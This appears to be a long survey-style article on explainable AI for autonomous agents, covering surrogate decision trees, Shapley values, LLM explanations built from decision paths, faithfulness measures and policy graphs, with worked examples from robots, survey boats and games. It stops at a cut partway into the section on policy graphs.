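# Explaining an autonomous agent's behaviour in natural language by breaking it into components

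## What it means to explain an agent through its parts

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each action. Examples include robots, game-playing programs, and language-model agents, which use a language model to work through a task by calling tools such as a web search. Users often want to know why an agent took a particular action, but they usually cannot read the process that picked it. One way to explain the action is to break the agent's decision-making into components that a person can name and describe separately, and then put the relevant ones into words.

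A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the basic terms. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment: its position on the floor, battery level and dust-sensor reading. Its *actions* are driving forward, turning and returning to the dock. Its *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that picks an action in each state. If the cleaner learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), its designer also supplied a *reward*, a number that follows each action, such as plus one for every gram of dust and minus fifty for running out of battery away from the dock. In the standard formulation, set out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a policy maps each state either to one action or to a probability for every action, and learning aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃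 + …, with a discount factor γ of at most 1. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

Suppose the cleaner turns back at 18 per cent battery and leaves the hall dirty. If a programmer wrote "below 20 per cent, go to the dock", that line explains the behaviour. A learned policy has no such line. In a very small world it could be a table with one row per state, but a hundred battery levels, ten thousand patches of floor and ten dust readings already make ten million rows, and a camera would add far too many states to list. Designers therefore store the policy, or Q, in a neural network, which consists of numerical weights with no entry for "battery low". Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a person needs additional steps to understand such an agent. Printing out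 Q would not explain the choice either. If docking scores 12.1 and carrying on scores 11.4, the cleaner docks, but each score combines the dust still to be collected with the risk of running flat, so the owner cannot tell which of them made the difference.

### Where the parts come from

Some agents have nameable parts because a designer put them there. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes agents whose programs consist of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions, arranged as a tree in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes an older example, an army training game in which a platoon's task of clearing a building splits into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. The assault splits further by floor and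 room, down to movement orders for individual soldiers.

When no such structure exists, an observer can infer components from what the agent does. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) does this with a policy graph. It simplifies the agent's states, counts how often each action follows each simplified state and which state comes next, and explains the agent's behaviour from those counts. Another option is to train a simpler model to imitate the agent, called a surrogate model, and explain that instead. The last option is to look for parts inside the agent's network, such as patterns of activity that accompany one kind of situation. Researchers call an agent *intrinsically* interpretable if its own policy is readable, and call an explanation *post hoc* if they construct it after training. A *model-agnostic* method works without looking inside the agent, while a *model-specific*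 one depends on the type of policy the agent uses.

A component's origin affects how far to trust it. Winikoff's agents run on their goal trees. A policy graph is a hypothesis about an agent that contains no graph, and Gimenez-Abalos concedes that a perfectly clear output may be a confabulation of the explaining method. Components made by designers can also be wrong. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that if a simulator's behaviours exist only as procedures, someone has to describe them by hand, and any later change to the simulator makes that description wrong until somebody updates it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, the weights by which a language network draws on different words of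 its input. Some researchers had taken these weights for a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

### From parts to an answer

Nearly all methods go through four stages, however they get their parts. They decompose the decision-making, select the components relevant to the question, put those into words (verbalisation) and check the result.

Winikoff's coffee robot illustrates decomposing and selecting. The robot has three plans for getting coffee. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has decent free coffee in her office, but it is available only when she is in. The shop's coffee is good but costs money. The robot takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. For the question "why did you get your own card?", Winikoff's algorithm returns six factors: the goal of getting kitchen coffee, the beliefs that the robot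 had a card, that a staff card was available and that Ann was out, and the preferences for its own card over a colleague's and for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. For "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", it returns only two, that the robot had a card and that it preferred using its own. The algorithm leaves out goals and conditions that the two options share.

This kind of selection saves a lot of reading. Across 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length once the full answer had more than ten factors. But selection can also remove information people want. In one scenario from Winikoff's survey, which yielded 104 usable responses, a robot turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive answer compared this with tossing the pancake, and people preferred the full answer. Winikoff guesses that participants had not expected a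 toss, so the filter left out something they wanted to hear, that the pancake was ready to turn.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) focuses on checking claims about a language-model agent against its log before turning them into an explanation. A language model first splits the user's goal into separately verifiable requirements. For each step, it uses the agent's next action to propose whether the agent is treating a requirement as settled. It also proposes whether the agent's notes or the tool outputs contain evidence that the requirement is settled. Ordinary code discards every proposal that lacks a valid pointer into the log. A requirement is labelled "ungrounded" if the agent treats it as settled but neither source supports this. A language model then writes the narrative, under instructions to mention nothing outside the checked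 report.

Scored strictly against annotations that people made directly from the logs, the reports recovered on average about 90 per cent of the requirements for one agent design (12 logs) and 64 per cent for another (8 logs). The check therefore worked better for one design than the other. Because it comes before the wording, the wording can still introduce errors.

### What people ask

What counts as relevant depends on the question, and different questions need different components.

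| Question | Asked of the vacuum cleaner | Components that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did you go back to the dock? | Conditions, goals or sources of reward behind the chosen action |
| Why not? | Why dock instead of finishing the hall? | The same for both options, reduced to the differences |
| What if? | What would you have done at 40 per cent battery? | Rules, a surrogate or the agent itself, run again on a changed state |
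| When do you? | When do you go back to the dock? | Components that cover the whole policy, such as a set of rules or a policy graph |
| What are you trying to do? | What are you doing in the hall? | Goals, from the designer or attributed from behaviour |

Winikoff distinguishes "why not" questions from "what if" questions, which are easy to confuse. A "why not" asks why the agent did one thing rather than another, while a "what if" asks about something that never happened. A log of one run records only what happened, so it is not enough by itself to answer a "what if". Gimenez-Abalos gives an example about goals from the cooking game *Overcooked*. The answer to "What do you intend to do?" is that the agent intends to deliver soup, and the answer to "How?" lists the moves it will make and the change each should bring about. He still listed as unfinished work the question of why the agent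 put soup ahead of adding an onion to the pot.

Most research in explainable robotics has focused on why-questions, though users might not have chosen that focus. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos and written accounts of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. The largest group, 21.4 per cent, concerned details of how the robot had carried out its task, and 12.6 per cent concerned its capabilities. The participants also rated how much each of their questions mattered to them. Questions about hypothetical situations and about how the robot makes sure it acts correctly were rated highest, and why-questions were rated second lowest. The ranking deserves some caution because the participants were watching clips of about half a minute, and someone whose own robot had just broken a plate might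 care more about why.

### Faithful, plausible, complete

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the behaviour. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person, faithful or not. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two because readers can judge only an explanation's plausibility. If they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation.

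Developers can train a text generator on people's explanations of an agent's actions. When a robot vacuum cleaner docks, the generator might produce "I was running low and did not want to get stuck", because people write this about similar scenes. But the network controlling the vacuum cleaner may have responded to fading daylight in the camera image. The generator's training does not tie its sentences to the network's computation, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Milani and colleagues warn against such rationalisations, which can increase people's trust without justifying it.

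*Completeness* is the degree to which an explanation covers everything that produced the behaviour, and a faithful explanation can be very incomplete. Core and colleagues describe a simulated fire team that throws a grenade into a room before entering. If the program stores this as a fixed procedure, the system can truthfully report that the throw is the step before entry. It cannot give the reason for the throw, because the programmer knew the reason but did not record it there.

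*Fidelity* is narrower than faithfulness and easier to measure. It is the share of states in which a surrogate chooses the same action as the agent, so a surrogate that agrees in 950 of 1,000 sampled states has a fidelity of 95 per cent. High fidelity does not establish faithfulness. Two vacuum cleaners could dock at the same moments, one because its battery is low and the other because a timer has run out. Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit that inferring the same reasons from the same decisions assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Gimenez-Abalos makes a similar assumption when he argues that, if a policy graph performs a task as well as the original agent, its explanations must capture the same processes. The vacuum cleaner example suggests that equal performance is not enough to show this.

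Papers also use the word "faithful" in different senses. Vineis and colleagues use it to mean agreement with the log. This is a weaker property, because a log records what the agent read and did but not the computation in between. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, because every explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers one concrete criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

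### Origins

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described Debrief, a system that answered questions on behalf of a simulated fighter pilot after a mission. Earlier expert systems had often explained themselves by replaying the rules they had applied, which gave users too much programming detail. Debrief instead recalled the situation in which the pilot had made a decision, then reran the decision with one attribute of the situation removed at a time. If the decision changed, Debrief counted the missing attribute as a reason. Seven reruns were enough to explain why the pilot had started to use its weapons. The method could miss reasons that depended on something being absent, and Johnson thought Debrief's English was weak, but the US Naval Reserve pilots who evaluated it found the explanations very helpful for validating the agent. Ten years later, van Lent and colleagues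 built their infantry game, in which a user could click on a soldier during the replay and question him. Core and colleagues credit van Lent's group with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence" for the game.

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, developed this early work into a research programme. An agent with "explainable agency" can justify the choices it made while planning, report what it did at different levels of detail, explain how events departed from the plan, and do so in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise. They knew of no system that met all four demands. They had in mind agents that search for explicit plans, but much of the field was already moving away from these. In the same year Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy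 Explanation*, presented algorithms that described robot controllers in words, whether a programmer had written the logic or a deep network had learned it. Saulières now counts more than 250 papers on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning. The field has most recently turned to language-model agents, and Vineis and colleagues note that most work on their execution logs is still meant to help developers find faults.

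## Surrogate models that imitate the agent

Building a surrogate model requires only a record of the agent's states and choices, not access to its internals, so the method works on hand-written software as well as neural networks. The explanation describes the surrogate, so it applies to the agent only if the two work alike.

### From a boat's log to a sentence

In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) built a surrogate to explain the behaviour of unmanned survey boats. The boats run SeeByte software that combines fixed decision logic with a reactive component that trades off several objectives. Companies like SeeByte keep adding behaviours for new customers, so a hand-written explanation module would soon be out of date. The researchers wanted one they could retrain instead.

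At any moment a boat is in one of six behaviours: waiting, transit, survey, holding position, replanned transit or obstacle avoidance. The surrogate must infer which one from a few facts about the boat's situation. To choose these facts, the researchers interviewed an expert from the company and drew the expert's account of the software as a tree of conditions. They then wrote a program that reduces the messages from eight channels on the boat to five features, which they call *ready plan*, *current objective*, *progress type*, *same objective* and *obstacle found*. Each feature takes one of a few fixed values.

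Ten simulated missions, averaging 22.5 minutes, yielded 5,056 instances. Each instance records the five feature values and the behaviour active at the time. The researchers trained five kinds of classifier to predict the behaviour from the features and scored each one on instances outside its training data.

| Classifier | How it picks a behaviour | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Applies a chain of tests to the features | 89.8% | 25 s |
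| Naive Bayes | Combines how often each feature value occurs with each behaviour | 82.5% | 0.1 s |
| K-nearest neighbours | Copies the most similar logged instances | 66.6% | 5 s |
| Support vector machine | Draws boundaries between the behaviours | 88.5% | 15 s |
| Multilayer perceptron | Runs the features through a small neural network | 89.9% | 148 s |

Accuracy here means fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the agent. Gavriilidis and colleagues chose a decision tree over a neural network because a person can read the tree, and the network was less than a tenth of a percentage point more accurate. They limited the tree to eight levels and fifteen leaves.

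The next step is to find which features were responsible for a prediction. With a decision tree, one can list the tests that led to the output. The researchers expected to need a neural network for more complex boats, and a network has no such tests to list, so they also calculated Shapley values, which work for any classifier. They could compare these values with the readable tree.

Finally, the system writes a structured record of the vessel, its behaviour, the cause and the time, and a rule-based generator turns the record into a sentence. In the researchers' example, the behaviour is transit and the cause is an obstacle, meaning the vessel is taking a route around something. They designed the framework to answer three questions: why the vessel did something, why it had to replan, and what it would do if its state were different. The surrogate makes the last question easy to answer, because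 an operator can change one feature and run the surrogate again. However, this shows what the surrogate would do, and the vessel itself might act differently.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In an explanation, the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give the standard formula for feature i in a set N of n features:

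φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ], summed over every group C of features that leaves out i

Here v(C) is the model's output when only the features in C are known, so the second bracket is the change in output when feature i also becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding feature i, taken over every order in which the features could become known (120 orders for five features).

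Suppose a surrogate of the robot vacuum cleaner estimates the probability of docking from the battery level and the dust reading. The average probability across all states is 0.30. Knowing only that the battery is at 18 per cent raises it to 0.80, knowing only that the floor is clean raises it to 0.50, and knowing both raises it to 0.90. If the battery is considered first, it adds 0.50 and the clean floor adds 0.10. If the floor is considered first, it adds 0.20 and the battery adds 0.40. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.45 for the battery and 0.15 for the floor. They sum to 0.60, the difference between the estimate for this state and the average. Averaging hides the fact that the clean floor matters less once the battery is known to be low.

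A classifier normally needs all its inputs, so someone has to decide what "knowing only the battery level" means. Filling the gap with an arbitrary value can create states that never occur, such as a boat that has no plan but is halfway through a survey, and the classifier's output for such a state means little. Qian and colleagues instead average the policy's output over states that match the known values, weighting each state by how likely the agent is to be in it given those values:

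v(C) = Σ Pr(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′), summed over states s′

The term s_C stands for the known feature values, and π(a | s′) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s′.

### Four moments in one mission

Gavriilidis and colleagues present four moments from a single mission, giving the surrogate's output, the features on the tree's path, the Shapley values and the generated sentence for each. The table below shows the absolute Shapley values and omits those under 0.01. The values are matched to features on the assumption that the paper lists both in the same order, which fits the researchers' remark that the current objective was the main contributor in scenario 1.

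| Scenario | What the boat was doing | Surrogate's output | Features on the tree's path | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving to the launch point | Transit | Progress type, current objective, same objective | Current objective 0.328, same objective 0.040, obstacle found 0.034 |
| 2 | Avoiding an obstacle on the way to a survey | Obstacle avoidance | Progress type, current objective, same objective, obstacle found | Current objective 0.282, obstacle found 0.061, same objective 0.010 |
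| 3 | Surveying | Transit (wrong) | Progress type, current objective, same objective | Current objective 0.328, same objective 0.040, obstacle found 0.034 |
| 4 | Surveying | Survey | Progress type | Current objective 0.160, progress type 0.159, same objective 0.031, obstacle found 0.017 |

In scenario 1 the sentence is correct, but the tree's path and the Shapley values give different explanations of the prediction. The tree tested the progress type, whose Shapley value is below 0.001, but not the presence of an obstacle, whose value is 0.034. The two can differ because the path lists only the tests that the tree applied in this state, whereas a Shapley value compares the state with others, including some for which the tree does test for obstacles. A designer who wants to complete the sentence "the boat did this because of…" can therefore get different features from the same surrogate, depending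 on the method.

In scenario 2, the boat changes course to avoid an obstacle, and the generated sentence correctly gives the obstacle as the reason. However, the current objective has the largest Shapley value, more than four times that of the obstacle, so the sentence does not follow from the largest attribution. It could have come from the predicted label alone, since "obstacle avoidance" already contains the reason. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that the attribution step found the cause.

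The surrogate fails in scenario 3. The boat has started its survey, but the progress type has the value 1, and the surrogate outputs transit. The generator then produces "USV Philos is moving towards the objective area to perform a survey." This sentence is fluent and specific but false, and an operator can't distinguish it from the correct sentence in scenario 1. The Shapley values don't help, because they match those of scenario 1 to the last printed digit. This would happen if the tree treats the two states alike in every test, though a copying error could also explain it. Even correct Shapley values wouldn't show that the output is wrong, because they explain the surrogate's output whether or not it is correct.

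Gavriilidis and colleagues infer that the five features leave out some internal state of the boat's software. In the simulations, the tree confused transit, survey and holding position, which they trace to moments when the progress type did not match the behaviour. Other errors occurred when an obstacle had triggered replanning but the boat found a way to carry on with its objective. The inference is reasonable, because if two moments have the same five feature values but different behaviours, no classifier that uses only these features can get both right. The nearly equal scores of the decision tree and the neural network also fit this explanation. The researchers suggest that more training data could improve accuracy, but correcting errors of this kind would require another feature.

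In scenario 4, the surrogate correctly outputs "survey" after testing only the progress type, which has a value unique to surveying. The Shapley values divide most of the credit almost equally between the progress type and the current objective. The researchers call the extra features reasonable causes, judging them by plausibility. The generated sentence uses none of these extra features and attributes the boat's lawnmower pattern (back and forth in parallel lines) to the fact that it is surveying, which gives the behaviour as its own cause.

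The researchers then tested the surrogate on two real boats on the Charles River in Boston. It predicted the behaviour correctly in 99 per cent of 1,331 instances, and its only errors were between survey and transit. This figure is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent in simulation, because the trial never used the holding-position behaviour, which had been involved in several of the simulated errors. Overall accuracy also depends on how much time a boat spends in easy states. The trial measured only the surrogate's predictions. The researchers evaluated the explanatory sentences informally and left a formal study with users for later.

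### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

The boats' software has names for its behaviours, but the logs of many agents contain only moves such as "went east", so someone has to infer that the agent is searching or rescuing. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to make this inference and a surrogate tree to supply the evidence.

They train the tree with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Training a simple model to reproduce a complex one is known as distillation, and DAgger does it in a loop:

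1. Run the agent and record each state together with the action that the agent takes.
2. Fit a decision tree to the records.
3. Let the tree act in the agent's place. For each state that it reaches, look up which action the agent would have taken there.
4. Add these states and actions to the records, fit a new tree and return to step 3.

With plain imitation, errors build up even if the tree did well on the original records. Suppose a tree copies the vacuum cleaner almost perfectly but turns slightly too late at one chair. It ends up in a corner that the real cleaner never enters, and it is likely to make another mistake there because the records contain no examples from that corner. The loop addresses this weakness in step 3, which collects examples from the places where the tree goes wrong.

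Formally, DAgger looks for

π̂ = arg min E[ L(s\*, a\*, π) ], over all policies π in Π

where Π is the set of permitted trees, s\* is a state, a\* is the agent's action in it, and L is a penalty for disagreeing with the agent. In words, the algorithm searches for the tree with the lowest average disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues say their method needs only observations of states and actions. But DAgger needs slightly more than a finished log, because it requires finding out what the agent would do in states that the tree has reached. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) fitted the tree to recorded runs alone. Qian and colleagues do the same with 1,000 episodes per game, arguing that these cover the states the agent actually encounters.

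How well a tree imitates the agent depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues later measured how often the tree and the agent chose the same action over 5,000 episodes. In a search-and-rescue task, they agreed 83 to 96 per cent of the time for two flexible strategies and every time for a fixed route. Agreement was 78 per cent in Pac-Man and 75 per cent in BabyAI, where an agent must walk to a particular object on a grid. The system gives an explanation only when the tree's action matches the agent's, so in BabyAI it would give none for about a quarter of the states. A similar check would have suppressed the false sentence in scenario 3, provided that the boat reported its real behaviour at that moment.

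### Decision paths as prompts

To explain one action, the system follows the tree from its root to an endpoint and records each test and its result. This sequence is the decision path. For the vacuum cleaner, the path might show that the battery is below 20 per cent and the cleaner is not already at the dock, so it drives to the dock.

The paths in the search-and-rescue task are much longer. Two agents, an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims, move through a grid of 20 rooms. They must enter a room to find out what it contains, and rubble can hide a victim. One path for the engineer has 32 tests. Most are negative, such as that the engineer is not in a certain room or that a room contains no rubble, so listing them all would give an accurate but almost useless explanation.

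The system converts the path into text and gives it to a language model, along with descriptions of the task and of what the path represents, and a few example explanations. The model then has to select the tests that matter and infer the agent's purpose from them. For instance, if an engineer's path mostly tests whether rooms are unexplored and includes no tests about rubble in plain sight, the model can infer that the engineer is exploring first and clearing rubble later.

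This inference also depends on what is missing from the path. According to the earlier version of the prompt, information absent from the path may be unimportant to the agent's current behaviour. When a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in a nearby room, the model replied that either the observation had failed to capture the victim or the medic had left it out of its decision. It is also possible that the medic did respond to the victim, but the tree did not need a test for the victim because another test separated the training examples equally well. In that first paper, Zhang and colleagues write that the path contains rules the agent "may have reasoned with", because the tree only approximates the agent.

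### Testing the language model's inferences

The researchers programmed three agents by hand, each with a known strategy, so that they could check whether the language model, GPT-4, inferred the right one. An agent following Search explores every room before it clears rubble or treats anyone. An agent following Rescue deals with rubble and victims as soon as it finds them. An agent following Fixed ignores everything and walks a set route. *Understanding Your Agent* calls Search "Explore" and Rescue "Exploit".

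They compared decision paths with two baselines. In the sampled-states baseline, GPT-4 received examples of the agent's states and actions instead of a path. In the other, it received only the current state and action. For Search and Rescue, they sorted the test states into three types. In long-term states, the agent was more than one step from its goal. In short-term states, it was about to reach its goal. In ambiguous states, both strategies would have produced the same action but would differ at the next step. They checked 20 explanations by hand for each combination. The table shows how often the explanation identified the agent's strategy.

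| Input to GPT-4 | Rescue: long-term | Rescue: short-term | Rescue: ambiguous | Search: long-term | Search: short-term | Search: ambiguous | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 70% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Sampled states | 75% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 70% | 0% | 5% |
| Current state only | 25% | 90% | 70% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The clearest result was in ambiguous states under Search, where GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases with decision paths and in none with either baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent in this task would rescue people straight away, so without evidence about the particular agent, it explained what a sensible rescuer would do. This also accounts for the respectable baseline scores in ambiguous Rescue states, where the assumption happened to be true.

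A path was less useful for identifying the exact goal. In long-term Search states, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90 per cent of cases but the room the agent was heading for in only 25 per cent. In short-term Search states, it identified the exact goal in 70 per cent of cases with the path and 95 per cent with the sampled-states baseline.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. With decision paths, it was right 80 to 95 per cent of the time in five of the six combinations of strategy and state type. In the sixth, short-term Rescue states, its accuracy was 40 per cent, below both baselines (75 and 65 per cent). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the path being local, since it contains the tests relevant to the current action and little about what comes next if that action completes the goal. For example, when an engineer is about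 to clear the rubble in front of it, the path is about that rubble, but the prediction requires knowing where the engineer will go afterwards. The researchers suggest adding the full current state to the prompt. Their account is plausible but perhaps incomplete, because the path is just as local in short-term Search states, where accuracy was 80 per cent.

For agents on a fixed route, GPT-4 predicted the next action in 65 per cent of cases when given sampled states, but identified the strategy in 5 per cent. The samples showed the agent moving north and south, and an agent in the northernmost row has to turn back, so GPT-4 could guess the move without knowing the reason for it. When given decision paths, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 80 per cent of cases but predicted the next action in only 40 per cent.

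The researchers also counted hallucinations, meaning statements that were false or that the input did not support. With decision paths, 0 to 15 per cent of explanations and 8 to 20 per cent of action predictions contained one, depending on the strategy and type of state. When GPT-4 received only the current state, hallucinations appeared in 12 to 60 per cent of explanations and 28 to 42 per cent of predictions. For the fixed route, 57 per cent of explanations based on sampled states contained a hallucination, compared with 30 per cent for the current state alone and 5 per cent for the decision path. Zhang and colleagues think that GPT-4 was more cautious when it had only the current state, and its explanations were correspondingly less informative. They found no significant correlation between hallucination rates and prediction accuracy.

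### What people made of the explanations

In the first user studies, people chose the more helpful of two explanations. In *Understanding Your Agent*, 40 participants made 1,106 such choices. They preferred explanations based on decision paths to those based on sampled states and to a template that spelled out the path test by test. They did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the ones based on decision paths. About half of the explanations based on sampled states contained a hallucination, but this made no significant difference to people's choices.

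In the first paper, Zhang and colleagues counted which features each kind of explanation mentioned. The template emphasised facts such as "not in room", while GPT-4 and the human expert emphasised the same features as each other. GPT-4 may have learned which features to emphasise partly from its prompt, because the example explanations there mentioned some of the same ones.

In a smaller study, ten people could question the language model for five minutes after reading an explanation. They found the questioning helpful when the agent followed Search and unnecessary when it followed Rescue. Like GPT-4, they had assumed that the agent would rescue victims first, so they had questions only when it did something else.

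The group's later study, with 29 participants, used a harder test. Participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They predicted significantly better with path-based explanations than with sampled-states explanations (odds ratio 14.15), the template (18.14) or no explanation (4.01). An odds ratio of 4 means the odds of a correct answer are four times as high, which would take someone from 50 to 80 per cent correct, while a ratio of 14 would take them to about 93 per cent.

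The paper matches the ratios to different comparisons in its main text and its appendix. In the main text, they are for sampled states, the template and no explanation, in that order. In the appendix, they are for no explanation, sampled states and the template. The order affects what we can conclude about the language model's contribution. If the appendix is right, the path-based explanations had their smallest advantage over the template, so much of the benefit came from the path itself. If the main text is right, people did worse with the template than with no explanation, and the path helped only after the language model had reworded it.

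Path-based explanations did not differ significantly from the expert's in this test, but the comparison rested on 16 cases in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not. That is too few to show that they are equally good. When rating helpfulness, participants preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones. They still preferred the path-based ones to the template, but no longer to those based on sampled states. Preference is evidently a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. In interviews, some participants recognised that a sampled-states explanation did not fit the agent's strategy and still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent.

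Participants also failed to spot hallucinations. Their judgements of whether an explanation contained false information were not significantly related to whether it did (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.61). The study had only 29 participants, mostly students, so it could have missed a modest ability to detect errors. Still, the result suggests that designers should prevent hallucinations before an explanation reaches users, rather than rely on users to catch them.

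These experiments used GPT-4, and the group's additional rankings used GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, all of which date from 2023 or earlier. Current models would probably hallucinate less. They could also make better use of sampled states, because they can read thousands of examples, whereas only five fitted into the prompt in the first paper. The current-state baseline scored zero in ambiguous Search states because those states are consistent with both strategies. A better model might answer that the strategy is unclear, but it could not infer the strategy from the current state alone.

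*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) also uses decision paths, in this case to explain a robot that takes part in group conversations. One version of the robot's network chooses its behaviour in stages, for example whether to address one person or everyone, then whether to start a topic or respond to one, then whether to ask a question or make a statement. A "flat" version chooses the complete behaviour in a single step. The researchers fitted surrogate trees to both versions and generated explanations from the paths. In an online study, 20 people preferred the explanations from the staged version and rated them as more helpful for understanding the robot. A surrogate can evidently benefit from an agent that already divides its decisions into named steps, but these ratings do not establish that the explanations were accurate.

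### Limits of surrogates

The trees described so far need structured inputs, such as "obstacle found" or "room (2, 2) contains rubble". A camera image consists of thousands of pixels, and a test such as "pixel 4,017 is darker than 0.3" would not help explain the agent's behaviour. For Atari games, Qian and colleagues use a neural network to compress the screen images into 16 numbers and fit the surrogate to these. Decision trees generally did better than linear models, which add up weighted features. This approach lets the surrogate handle images, but the 16 numbers have no names. Qian and colleagues use a multimodal language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe the surrogates in words. If the resulting text equates feature 7 with a nearby ghost, someone also has to check that claim.

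A person also chooses which features the surrogate can use, so its explanations cannot include a cause outside that list. On the boats, wrong predictions revealed the missing state variable. If one of the five features had happened to change at the same time as that variable, the omission would have been harder to notice, because the surrogate would have predicted well while consistently attributing the behaviour to the wrong feature.

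A surrogate with high fidelity can also be uninformative. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents that Qian and colleagues trained took the same action throughout its recorded games, so its Shapley values were negligible. A surrogate that always outputs this action would agree with the agent in every recorded state but would not explain why the agent's training produced this policy.

Even with a varied policy and a full list of features, a surrogate can misrepresent the agent's reasons, because it learns from the agent's actions and two systems can act alike for different reasons. The researchers behind the search-and-rescue studies acknowledge that no method of this type can guarantee an account of the agent's actual decision-making. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people anticipate a pet's behaviour by attributing wishes to it. This is a good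 defence if the user works next to the robot and wants to know where it will go next. It is much weaker for an engineer looking for a fault, because changing the feature named in the explanation may not change the agent's behaviour.

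## Policy graphs and attributed intentions

A policy graph combines what an agent tends to do in each situation with what tends to happen next, so a user can follow the agent's likely course several steps ahead. A surrogate tree can predict the agent's next action but does not represent what that action leads to. Researchers first used policy graphs to describe the conditions under which an agent takes a given action, and later to explain its actions by the goals they serve.

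### Counting what the agent does

To build a policy graph, someone first chooses a set of predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a state. For the robot vacuum cleaner, these might be "the battery is low", "the bin is full" and "the dock is within reach". All states with the same pattern of true and false predicates become one node, so three predicates give at most eight nodes, however many battery levels and patches of floor there are. The builder then goes through a record of the agent's behaviour and counts, for each node s, how often the agent took each action a and which node s′ came next. The counts give a probability for each edge of the graph:

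P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The first factor on the right describes the agent's policy and the second describes its surroundings. Suppose the log contains 200 moments when the cleaner was in the hall with a low battery. It drove towards the dock in 160 of them. It got there 144 times, and a closed door stopped it the other 16 times. The policy factor is 160/200 = 0.8, the environment factor is 144/160 = 0.9, and the edge from the hall to the dock has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

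In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) stress that each of these numbers can be traced to particular observations. Multiplying them along a path also requires the Markov property, the assumption that the next step depends only on the current node. If the cleaner gives up on a door after three attempts and no predicate records the attempts, the assumption fails.

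The main difficulty is choosing the predicates. If there are too few, one node covers situations in which the agent behaves differently, and if there are too many, most nodes appear only once or twice in the log and the estimates become unreliable. Standard statistics do not always reveal a bad choice. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for going up when a traffic light is green and penalised for going up when it is red. A graph that merges green with yellow cannot represent the one choice that earns the reward. It still scores better on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent's next action is, than a graph that separates green from the other two colours. Green is rare in the example, so merging it with yellow adds little entropy, and most of the uncertainty comes from red, where the agent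 picks at random among three harmless directions.

A more direct check is to let the graph act in the agent's place, drawing each action from P(a | s), and compare the scores. The researchers did this in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where two agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, scoop it into a dish and deliver it. In one layout a counter divides the kitchen, and the agent on the left has to pass onions and dishes across it. One of the agents on the right had learned to work with an imitation of a human player, and the pair scored about 108 points on average. When the predicates left out the partner's location, the replacement lost all 108 points. When they included it, the replacement did as well as the original or slightly better. (This reads the negative numbers in the paper's results as losses. The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but the largest "loss" equals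 the pair's whole score.)

### When, what and why not

Hayes and Shah introduced the technique in a 2017 paper and used the graph to answer three kinds of question about a robot. In each case, their algorithms find the nodes the question is about and then search for a short description of them.

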